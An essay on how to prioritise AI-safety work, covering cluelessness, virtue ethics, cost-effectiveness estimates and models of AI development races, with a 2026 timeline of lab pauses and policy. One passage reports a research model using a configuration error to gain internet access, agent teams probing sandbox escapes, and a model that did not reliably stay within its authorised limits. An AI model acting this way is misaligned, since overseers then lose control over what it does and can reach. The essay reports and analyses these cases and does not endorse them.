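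Dickens's exception also limits the claim more than it may seem to. If a cash grant does 1 unit of good, and an AI safety project of the same cost could do either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm, the project's expected value is 20 when its chance of helping is 51 per cent and −20 when it is 49 per cent. A rough estimate can show that the stakes are a thousand times larger, but the choice depends on whether the project is more likely to help than to harm, and the size of the stakes is no evidence about that.

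Another participant listed about eight assumptions that the case for putting AI safety first depends on, such as short timelines and confidence that the field has learned from its mistakes. If each assumption independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, there would be only a 17 per cent chance that all eight were. A thousandfold advantage would then shrink to about 170-fold if the work achieved nothing when any assumption was false, and it might disappear if the work did harm in those cases.

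Ngo points out that a communist could use similar reasoning to show that a revolution is orders of magnitude more cost-effective than GiveDirectly. Such a calculation only restates a conclusion that comes from the communist's worldview. It is still useful for showing which assumptions the conclusion needs, but it gives a sceptic no independent reason to accept them.

People who advise donors have had to deal with this. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for public estimates of how far giving $10 million to a particular group would reduce the risk of extinction from AI. GiveWell rates global health charities using published trials. Dickens replied that nobody could match that rigour, because anyone making the estimate would have to invent some of the inputs, and changing them would change the results radically. He still thinks people underrate such estimates. He gave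 the example of his own rough comparison of ordinary animal advocacy with a test of how AI models deal with animal welfare. Within hours, a reader who knew the test's budget told him that it had cost about a tenth of what he had assumed, which would make it about ten times as cost-effective. The reader could correct the error because Dickens had written down the cost he had assumed.

Others who answered Trazzi gave reasons to expect less from a public ranking. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker who used to work at GiveWell, said that estimates in AI go out of date quickly. A research method can go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought a single ranking was bound to fail but that it might be useful to estimate what a grant would achieve if a stated worldview were true.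 Our funder could do this by scoring each project under its first adviser's assumptions and again under its second's. Projects that do well on both need no further argument, and for the rest the funder would know which disagreement matters. An adviser at Longview Philanthropy said the organization does use cost-effectiveness estimates when recommending AI projects to large donors. So some people in the field find the estimates useful, although this doesn't show that they improve decisions.

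### Virtue as an answer to cluelessness

Ngo suggested in the same discussion that virtue ethics is already a kind of integral altruism. Under virtue ethics, people try to act as a person of good character would, without having to add up all the consequences. That makes it attractive to people who accept the argument for cluelessness. DiGiovanni himself grants in *Cluelessness* that virtues such as compassion still matter.

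*A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* develops the idea, although Vinding, its author, doubts that people really are clueless. He describes virtue as a safety net for when other moral views offer no guidance. For example, a general might be able to stop soldiers from torturing prisoners but have no idea how doing so would affect the next thousand years. A view that counts all consequences equally wouldn't help the general decide, but any compassionate person would end the torture.

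Vinding argues that virtue can also support effectiveness. He thinks it is more compassionate to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save 10, even for someone who has no idea what the long-run effects will be. Similarly, a virtuous donor would prefer a charity with a strong record of preventing suffering to one picked at random.

These examples show that virtuous people still have to compare options. Vinding's donor counts chickens and checks records, but considers only visible effects. In AI strategy, few of the effects that matter are visible yet. None of our funder's applicants has a record of preventing AI catastrophes, and a compassionate funder still wouldn't know whether training evaluators would prevent more suffering than screening DNA orders. A reader of Ngo's *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) raised a similar concern, agreeing with much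 of it but saying they didn't think people could work out what to do from "be virtuous" alone.

A deeper objection is that cluelessness can also undermine the reason for wanting a virtue. Someone who values honesty for its own sake needn't know its effects in a thousand years. But if they value it because honest people make the whole future better, they are relying on a claim about total consequences, which is as subject to cluelessness as any other. A virtue defined as helping everyone impartially has the same problem, because nobody could tell whether they were practising it.

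Ngo answers that people reasonably trust their disgust at certain foods without knowing why they have it, because some process shaped their bodies to work well. He argues that people can trust cooperative instincts such as honesty in a similar way, and that following them should help humanity avoid pointless conflict. Defenders of the cluelessness argument reply that feedback shaped disgust, since people who ate rotten meat fell ill. Feedback shaped honesty too, but only through whether small groups cooperated, which is very different from improving the far future. Ngo responds that individuals also face decisions with no precedent, such as whether to emigrate to America in the 1700s, and that a movement can learn general lessons from its mistakes. His case is convincing for the next decade, when people can observe whether honest developers earn more trust from governments, but much weaker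 for the far future, about which no one has had any feedback.

Some people try to avoid the objection by choosing intellectual virtues, such as humility about what they know and the courage to keep studying a hard question. You can practise these without knowing how the far future will turn out. They might lead an altruist who is clueless about long-term effects to study whether anyone can predict them. A critic pointed out that practising even these virtues would change the risk of extinction, in a direction nobody knows. So virtue can give the funder a reason to act, but not the impartial reason it was looking for.

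Vinding has also proposed an alternative that still considers only consequences. Suppose you are 95 per cent confident that all consequences count equally, and 5 per cent confident that only those you can realistically assess count. If you are clueless about the total, the first view gives you no reason to prefer any option, so you follow the second.

This works if you ignore a view that gives no verdict and decide by the other one. It fails if you add up the values the two views assign. Suppose the first view, weighted at 95%, puts a grant's value anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000, and the second, weighted at 5%, puts it at 10. The weighted total then runs from −949.5 to 950.5, so you still can't tell whether to make the grant. Vinding therefore needs a reason to ignore the clueless view rather than include its range in the total.

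People also disagree about whether virtue or consequences are easier to check. Ngo thinks it plausible that Bankman-Fried sincerely shared most of effective altruism's stated principles but lacked the ordinary ethics that the movement took for granted. On this view, a colleague watching for dishonesty might have noticed the danger long before the exchange went bankrupt. But people are good at convincing themselves that they are virtuous, so this quicker feedback has to come from somebody else. Even then, someone accused of dishonesty can dismiss the accuser as biased, whereas a failed project is harder to explain away.

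### Following curiosity in safety research

Researchers face a similar choice when they decide what to study. Some have an attitude that Vaintrob and her colleagues call "curiosity first". They expect the most important results to come from people who want to understand something deeply, and they think that constantly asking about impact gets in the way. The impact of basic research is hard to foresee, so a researcher who insisted on a clear benefit in advance would avoid many of the best questions.

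Critics reply that curiosity also drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous. They worry particularly about safety problems that are hard to see or explain to the managers and officials who decide when to release a system. These decision-makers will usually delay a release until a problem they understand is solved, but not for a problem they have never noticed. Work on the visible problems can therefore bring the release forward.

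Suppose a company will release a powerful system once it has fixed the last fault its managers can see, which would normally take three years. The system has another fault, which only two specialists understand and which will take them two years to explain and fix. On that schedule, they would finish a year before the release. If a brilliant researcher becomes fascinated by the visible fault and fixes it in one year, the company will release the system a year before the specialists are done. The researcher's work is a real contribution to safety, but it makes the release more dangerous because the system goes out with the other fault unfixed.

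Defenders of curiosity say that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field became dangerous when it set this aside to pursue easily measured performance. One defender admitted that such explanations are easy to construct after the event. The argument about hidden faults can also support either side, because a researcher with no interest in managers' priorities may be more likely to notice a problem that nobody else can see.

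The dispute is partly about how far habits can replace explicit reasoning. One critic argues that people refined their virtues and rules of thumb through many generations of mistakes in a slowly changing world, and that such habits aren't enough to produce a good strategy on the first attempt when the world changes fast. He credits explicit reasoning with nuclear deterrence theory and much sound economic policy, though he finds good examples hard to find. The reply is that good strategy depends on curiosity about strategy itself. If so, curious people would also ask how their results will be used, and the researcher in the example would have asked the company, before starting work, what it was waiting for.

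### Where habits can stand in for a list

These arguments suggest that a mindset can replace a ranked list when decisions are many, small, quick and reversible, but not when people must divide a scarce resource or make a commitment that is hard to undo.

A habit can replace comparison for small decisions because comparing options can cost more than it gains. Suppose someone on a funder's staff makes 400 small decisions a year, such as which applicant to call back first. A careful comparison takes three hours, and following a habit takes five minutes. If staff time costs $100 an hour, comparing every time would cost about $117,000 more than following the habit. If comparing improved each decision by $200 on average, the gain would be $80,000. For a single grant of $5 million, however, 100 hours of comparison would cost $10,000 and pay for itself if it improved the grant's value by 0.2 per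 cent.

Reversibility limits the damage from a bad habit. If a habit leads to the wrong decision one time in five and each mistake costs $1,000 a week, the average loss per decision is $400 when people notice and correct mistakes within two weeks, but $104,000 when they cannot reverse them for ten years.

The boundary needs amending, partly because small decisions can add up to a large one. If 100 decisions each miss by $10,000 in random directions, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically off by about $100,000. If the same habit pushes them all in one direction, the total is off by $1 million. Similarly, a hundred researchers who each follow their curiosity for a month can easily change course, but if they all have similar tastes, the field may neglect a problem for years without anyone having decided to. Someone therefore needs to review the combined result from time to time,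 which means comparing options.

Habits can also guide some decisions that are hard to undo, provided the right answer is to refuse, as when the funder refuses to create unchecked power. A rule of refusing stops working when the refusal also can't be undone, for example when a government has one chance to sign a treaty that would give a new agency great power.

| Decision | Are habits enough? |
|---|---|
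| Which odd test result to investigate first | Yes, because a mistake costs an hour |
| Whether to back a plan that creates unchecked power | Yes, if refusing keeps other options open |
| What a researcher studies this month | Yes, if someone reviews what the whole field is studying |
| Which of two sound projects gets the last $5 million | No, because one project's gain is the other's loss |
| Whether to sign a treaty that is on offer only once | No, because signing and refusing are both hard to undo |

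The boundary identifies the decisions that call for a comparison, but Ngo's objections suggest that there may be no one who can make that comparison well. If the funder can't tell good research from bad, its ranking of the two projects may be no better than a coin toss, yet it still has to divide the $5 million. It could split the money if half is enough for each project, or toss a coin to choose one and save its staff's time.

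### Hidden rankings and hidden habits

Some critics would reject the boundary because they think an orientation is just an unwritten ranking. Integral altruism provides some evidence for this view. Integral Altruism's *doing good with wisdom and rationality* describes the movement's goal as the same as effective altruism's, "to do the most good", and "most" implies a comparison. One supporter said he is relatively negative about unconditional cash grants and thinks effective altruists undervalue arts charities, so he evidently ranks some causes.

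The network also has to compete for money. The funding request in Manifund's *integral altruism* includes up to $60,000 to pay Euan McLean, who interviewed the 17 AI safety experts and now runs the network, to work on it full time. With less money, he would work full time for a proportionally shorter period. A donor who sympathises with every principle still has to decide whether $60,000 would do more good there or elsewhere.

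A funder could look for an unstated ranking in its own past decisions. If it chose biosecurity over alignment in nine of ten cases where the proposals seemed equally good, chance is an unlikely explanation, since ten tosses of a fair coin give nine or more heads only about 1 per cent of the time. The funder would do better to state the preference and let people challenge it.

But not every orientation contains a ranking. The three perspectives in the earlier table produce circular choices, which no ordering of the causes can reproduce. A flat refusal to create unchecked power doesn't fit a scoring formula either, because no finite benefit score would outweigh it. Many habits also don't set priorities. For example, a team can investigate every odd result without deciding whether misalignment matters more than biological attack.

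The opposite challenge is that every ranking depends on habits that nobody has ranked. Before anyone multiplies S by T, somebody has chosen which problems to list, how finely to divide them, whose estimates to trust and when to stop looking for more. For example, dividing misuse into two categories changed how much money it received under an equal split. Ranking the methods of ranking wouldn't avoid this, because it would require another method, and so on.

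McLean has a related worry about effective altruism. He feels that it used to focus on asking how to do the most good and now focuses more on a short list of careers. If a list becomes part of a movement's identity, its members may stop using the habits that produced it and miss a consideration that would overturn it.

This is a good reason to keep revising lists, but a list still differs from a hunch because it contains figures that people can question. Suppose a colleague asks why the funder listed only $10 million of existing effort on concentration of power. The staff might find that they counted only the groups they already knew, and that the true figure is $40 million. That would cut the score from 0.030 to 0.0075 and move the problem from first place to last.

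## How competition shortens deliberation

The funder's staff could take their time over the figure for existing effort because nobody was competing with them to make a grant, but an AI developer that stops to check a new model may lose its lead. The Delphi panel put such competition among the most severe AI risks. It also hinders every method of deciding, because ranking problems, testing options against many futures and tracing an odd result to its cause all take time.

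### When a developer stops checking

How much checking a developer gives up depends on how close its rival is and how much the developer minds losing. The following model and its figures are invented for illustration.

A developer has an AI model that would cause a disaster with probability q if released today. Checking and repairing it for t months cuts that probability to q × e^(−kt), where k measures how fast the checks work. Meanwhile a rival overtakes at rate r, so the developer is still ahead after t months with probability e^(−rt). A safe victory is worth 1 to the developer, a disaster is worth 0, and being overtaken is worth w. If the developer checks for t months and then releases, its expected value is

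e^(−rt) × (1 − q × e^(−kt)) + w × (1 − e^(−rt))

The first part covers the cases where the developer is still ahead, and the second covers those where the rival got there first.

To find the best stopping time, call the remaining risk R and consider a little more checking. It lowers the risk at the rate kR. But at the rate r, it swaps a release worth 1 − R for being overtaken, which is worth w. The developer should stop when the two balance, at kR = r(1 − R − w), which gives

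R = r(1 − w) / (k + r)

If q is already at or below this level, the developer doesn't check at all. With q = 0.5 and k = 1 a month, the results are these:

| Rival's monthly rate (r) | Value of being overtaken (w) | Time spent checking | Risk at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.7 months | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 months | 33% |
| 1 | 0 | none | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 months | 7% |

Every developer in this model weighs the risks carefully. The one in the second row calculates correctly and still releases with a one-in-three chance of disaster, because it considers being overtaken just as bad. The one in the last row, which would be fairly content with a rival's success, checks for two months, even though it then loses the race 63 per cent of the time.

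The model leaves out many things, most importantly that the rival's system may be unsafe. In the last row, the total chance of disaster is about 2 per cent if the rival's system is harmless, but 34 per cent if that system has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

The model also treats overtaking as equally likely on every day. A developer with a secure two-month lead could check for two months without being overtaken and cut the risk to 7 per cent, however much it hated losing. The model also keeps r fixed, although real rivals speed up or slow down in response to each other. It uses only the developer's values, so other people's losses count only if the developer cares about them.

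### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which the rivals' choices affect one another. Several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

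Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and then the cut only adds risk. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

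With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger. More information about capabilities also raises it, which surprised the three researchers. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the large risks.

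Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it when skill matters much more than cutting corners. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, with each team knowing only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams but 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which skimping on safety saves little time. In their model, however, each team chooses a safety level once and can't watch what its rivals do and respond, which matters a great deal for the result about information.

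### When shared danger slows a race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace. There is no risk while the more advanced company stays within what that knowledge can handle. If it goes further, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits.

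A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on where it falls:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a safe pace, and racing is an equilibrium;
- between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria;
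- above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and permanent racing by both isn't.

When α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1 if g = 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4 if g = 0.8. A hazard of 0.45 therefore leads to racing in the first case but can support a safe pace in the second. Faster safety research helps here partly because a company that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

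In the middle zone, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races gets a payoff of 0.340, compared with 0.345 from racing immediately. Slowing down alone leaves the leader slightly worse off, even though both companies would be better off if both slowed down.

The earlier warning about information needs qualifying, because some information can help companies hold back. A company can slow down more safely if it would soon see a rival break away and could respond. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can develop models in secret for months before deploying them, because one that cheats can build a large lead before its rivals find out. An outside evaluator's report could easily reveal both how close a rival is, which may tempt a team to cut corners, and that the rival has slowed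 down, which may let the team slow down too.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that suspect their rival might never stop, whatever the danger. When trust is low, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster. At middling trust, quicker detection can at first make things worse, because each company loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

These results describe perfectly calculating companies, and there is little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and varied how much they stood to lose from the risk. It found that falling behind pushed people towards the unsafe choice. But the participants risked only their own results in a short game, so the experiment doesn't show how managers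 would treat a danger to everyone.

### Decisions under pressure in 2026

Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and said "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that month that he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

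On 24 February Anthropic brought a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into force. The old version included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the stopping model, a developer with a secure lead loses nothing by checking. Such a policy therefore promises restraint only when the developer has little to lose by it, and not when the race is close. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a company that pauses alone in a close race may give the lead to a less careful developer.

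OpenAI paused twice, both times after its own systems had exceeded their limits. The first incident was in July. On 18 August the company announced that it had stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Then on 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories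 urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down.

The AI companies' agreement on the principle did not change their incentives. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump as obstacles. They point out that the companies could, in theory, slow down at any time.

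OpenAI's second pause began eight days after the essay, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access, used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It restarted training on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

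Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The US government responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that they will "aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

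On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Small-scale research continues. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also began an experiment in which, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will delay again if its safeguards aren't good enough in January.

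In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is equally likely to overtake Anthropic at any moment and needs three months on average, it has a 39 per cent chance of doing so within six weeks. If Anthropic instead has a secure lead of three months, the delay halves that lead but Anthropic stays in first place.

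Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can tell when training starts. It also notes that new products went on sale on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. But it accepts that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The post also mentions a longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

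The companies therefore gave up time and probably money. But each decided for itself when it was safe to continue, and outsiders have little evidence of how much safer the systems became in the meantime.

### Do thresholds hold when they bind?

Some people conclude from such cases that a company should fix its limits before it faces pressure to relax them. Suppose that in a calm month a developer puts the rival's rate at 0.1 and promises not to release above a 9 per cent risk. Just before the release, rumours convince its managers that the rate is 0.5. On that estimate, they would now accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. If the rumours are false, keeping the promise prevents a bad mistake.

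If the rumours are true, the managers haven't misjudged anything. They would gain from an earlier release by the company's own values, so they have a reason to rewrite the limit they promised to keep. A threshold fixed in advance therefore protects well against panic but only weakly against a real change in incentives.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains why companies resist precise limits. Vague limits give managers more flexibility in dealing with competitors and regulators. A limit that causes false alarms also loses credibility, and staff press to relax it. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals would let a company lower its required safeguards if another company passed a capability threshold without them. Such a clause openly accounts for competition, but if five companies adopt it and one passes the threshold without the safeguards,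 the other four can lower theirs.

Anthropic's decision in February is the clearest evidence that pledges can fail, but it doesn't prove that limits never work. The company changed its policy openly, which is better than breaking it in secret. Outsiders also can't count the releases that internal limits have delayed.

The opposite lesson is that only a company's culture or outside rules can be relied on. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence for culture, because managers chose to stop though no outside rule forced them to. Yet both of OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of foresight, if Amodei's account is accurate. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that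 some want to stop training new ones. But cautious staff may not get their way if the managers who set the schedule disagree.

The evidence on outside rules is mostly theoretical. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that divide their computing power between research to make AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies complete this transition in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 4 per cent.

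A company that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added danger. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down less than it does, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. In Gan's model, the White House Accord doesn't slow the race either, because it audits safety without limiting speed. Even requiring every company to put a quarter of its computing power into safety would, on its own, lower the chance of catastrophe only to 54 per cent.

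These figures illustrate a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's worked example, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would put half their computing power into capability research. Because the model assumes that companies race this hard, it can't be used as evidence that they do. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed behaviour. The claim that a shared rule achieves more than restraint by a single company depends less on the exact numbers.

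Amodei's November proposals include such a rule. Companies near the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and authorities could block training or release if safeguards fell short. Mynavi News reports that he considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. On the same day, OpenAI asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones.

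In the stopping model, r is zero during a wait that binds everyone. If the developer spends the time checking, a 14-day wait cuts the risk from 50 to 31 per cent, a 60-day wait to 7 per cent and a 90-day wait to 2.5 per cent. These figures assume that no rival escapes the rule. Amodei says leading US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the next model by its full length, US companies would be delayed by six to nine months over three generations. They would lose most or all of their lead unless China adopted a similar rule.

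David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. An audit that costs $5 million would indeed take half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. However, the proposals cover only companies whose models are at or near the frontier, so most small companies would be exempt. That leaves a danger Ya Libnan mentions in reply to Sacks, that anyone can download smaller models and remove their safeguards.

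Even without a full system of regulation, companies could also face a financial penalty for ignoring a threshold. Mengesha proposes a public register in which companies file plans for what they will do if certain events occur, backed by a bond that they lose if they fail to act. The bond must be large enough to make breaking a promise more expensive than keeping it. If keeping a promise to delay would cost a company $300 million, it will break the promise and forfeit a bond of $100 million. A bond of $400 million would be enough if inspectors always detected a breach, but if they detected only half of breaches, the bond would have to exceed $600 million.

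Each lesson is therefore only partly right. A limit fixed in advance helps a company that wants to keep to it, because it settles arguments that tired managers might lose. But once competitors make the limit harder to keep, it needs outside support, which the companies themselves asked for in November.

### Fast decisions can be careful ones

Another reply is that people can deliberate both quickly and well. The best-known case for this is *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), by the management researcher Kathleen Eisenhardt. She studied eight makers of small computers, an industry in which technology and competitors changed very quickly. She interviewed their chief executives and top managers to reconstruct how each company had made a major decision. The fast companies took less than about four months, while the slow ones took at least six and often more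 than a year.

The fast companies used more information than the slow ones, mainly up-to-date figures on their own operations and markets, whereas the slow companies relied more on planning and forecasts. The fast companies also considered more alternatives and compared several at once. Their chief executives took advice from the whole team but relied most on one or two experienced colleagues. When the team couldn't agree, the chief executive and the manager responsible made the decision instead of waiting for consensus. The fast companies also tended to perform better.

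In the stopping model, these habits raise k, the speed at which checking reduces risk. With r = 0.5 and w = 0, doubling k from 1 to 2 lowers the risk at release from 33 to 20 per cent, although the developer spends about the same time on checks. Halving the rival's rate would have the same effect. Our funder might therefore do as much good by funding faster tests as by funding a campaign that slowed the race by half, and faster tests may be easier to achieve.

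Eisenhardt's study has limits as a guide to AI. It covered only eight companies, and success may have led to faster decisions rather than the reverse, since a company with money and confident managers can commit more easily. Her companies also got feedback from customers within months, and a bad decision hurt mainly the company that made it. Some checks on AI also can't be sped up. To learn whether a model's behaviour changes over six weeks of continuous work, someone has to run it for six weeks or find a reliable substitute test.

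Her findings support preparation more than haste. A developer can decide in a week without deliberating less if it already has current test results, several release plans and an agreed person to settle disputes, but not if it starts arranging these when a rival announces a launch.

### Racing because rivals are worse

Some people think racing is justified when someone less careful would otherwise be likely to win. If a reckless company is about to release a dangerous system, a careful company that slows down makes it more likely that the reckless one will win.

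The stopping model can represent this argument. Suppose the developer doesn't mind who wins and wants only to avoid a disaster, and let d be the chance that the rival's system causes one. Being overtaken is then worth 1 − d, and the developer should stop checking at a risk of rd/(k + r). With r = 0.5, k = 1 and a starting risk of 50 per cent, this gives:

| Danger of the rival's system (d) | Time spent checking | Risk at release |
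|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 months | 1.7% |
| 50% | 1.1 months | 17% |
| 100% | 0.4 months | 33% |

A worse rival justifies checking for less time and releasing earlier, but at this rate of overtaking it never justifies skipping the checks. Even if the rival were certain to cause a disaster, the developer should still check until its own risk had fallen to 33 per cent.

The rival's speed is also fixed in this argument. Suppose d is 50 per cent, and the developer's racing makes the rival twice as fast, raising r from 0.25 to 0.5. The total chance of disaster then rises from 23 to 31 per cent, even if the developer chooses the best moment to release. A company that enters a race to make it safer needs to lower the risk by more than this increase.

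*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, explains that Anthropic's stated strategy, the "race to the top", means showing that responsible practices are possible so that competitors copy them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Thezvi accepts that this happens but thinks Anthropic's standards are still badly inadequate. He adds that Anthropic's racing also makes others race, and that a company could set the same example from second place.

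Whether a company is right to hurry depends largely on whether its rival really is less careful, and companies are poor judges of that. They see little of one another's safety work, and each has an interest in believing that it is the careful one. Suppose two companies each think the other would release at a 50 per cent risk, so each plans to release at 17 per cent. If an evaluator they both trusted told them that neither would release at 50 per cent, each would have reason to keep checking until its risk fell below 6 per cent. If the evaluator found that one company would release at 50 per cent, the other would be right to hurry, and a government would have good reason to stop the less careful company.
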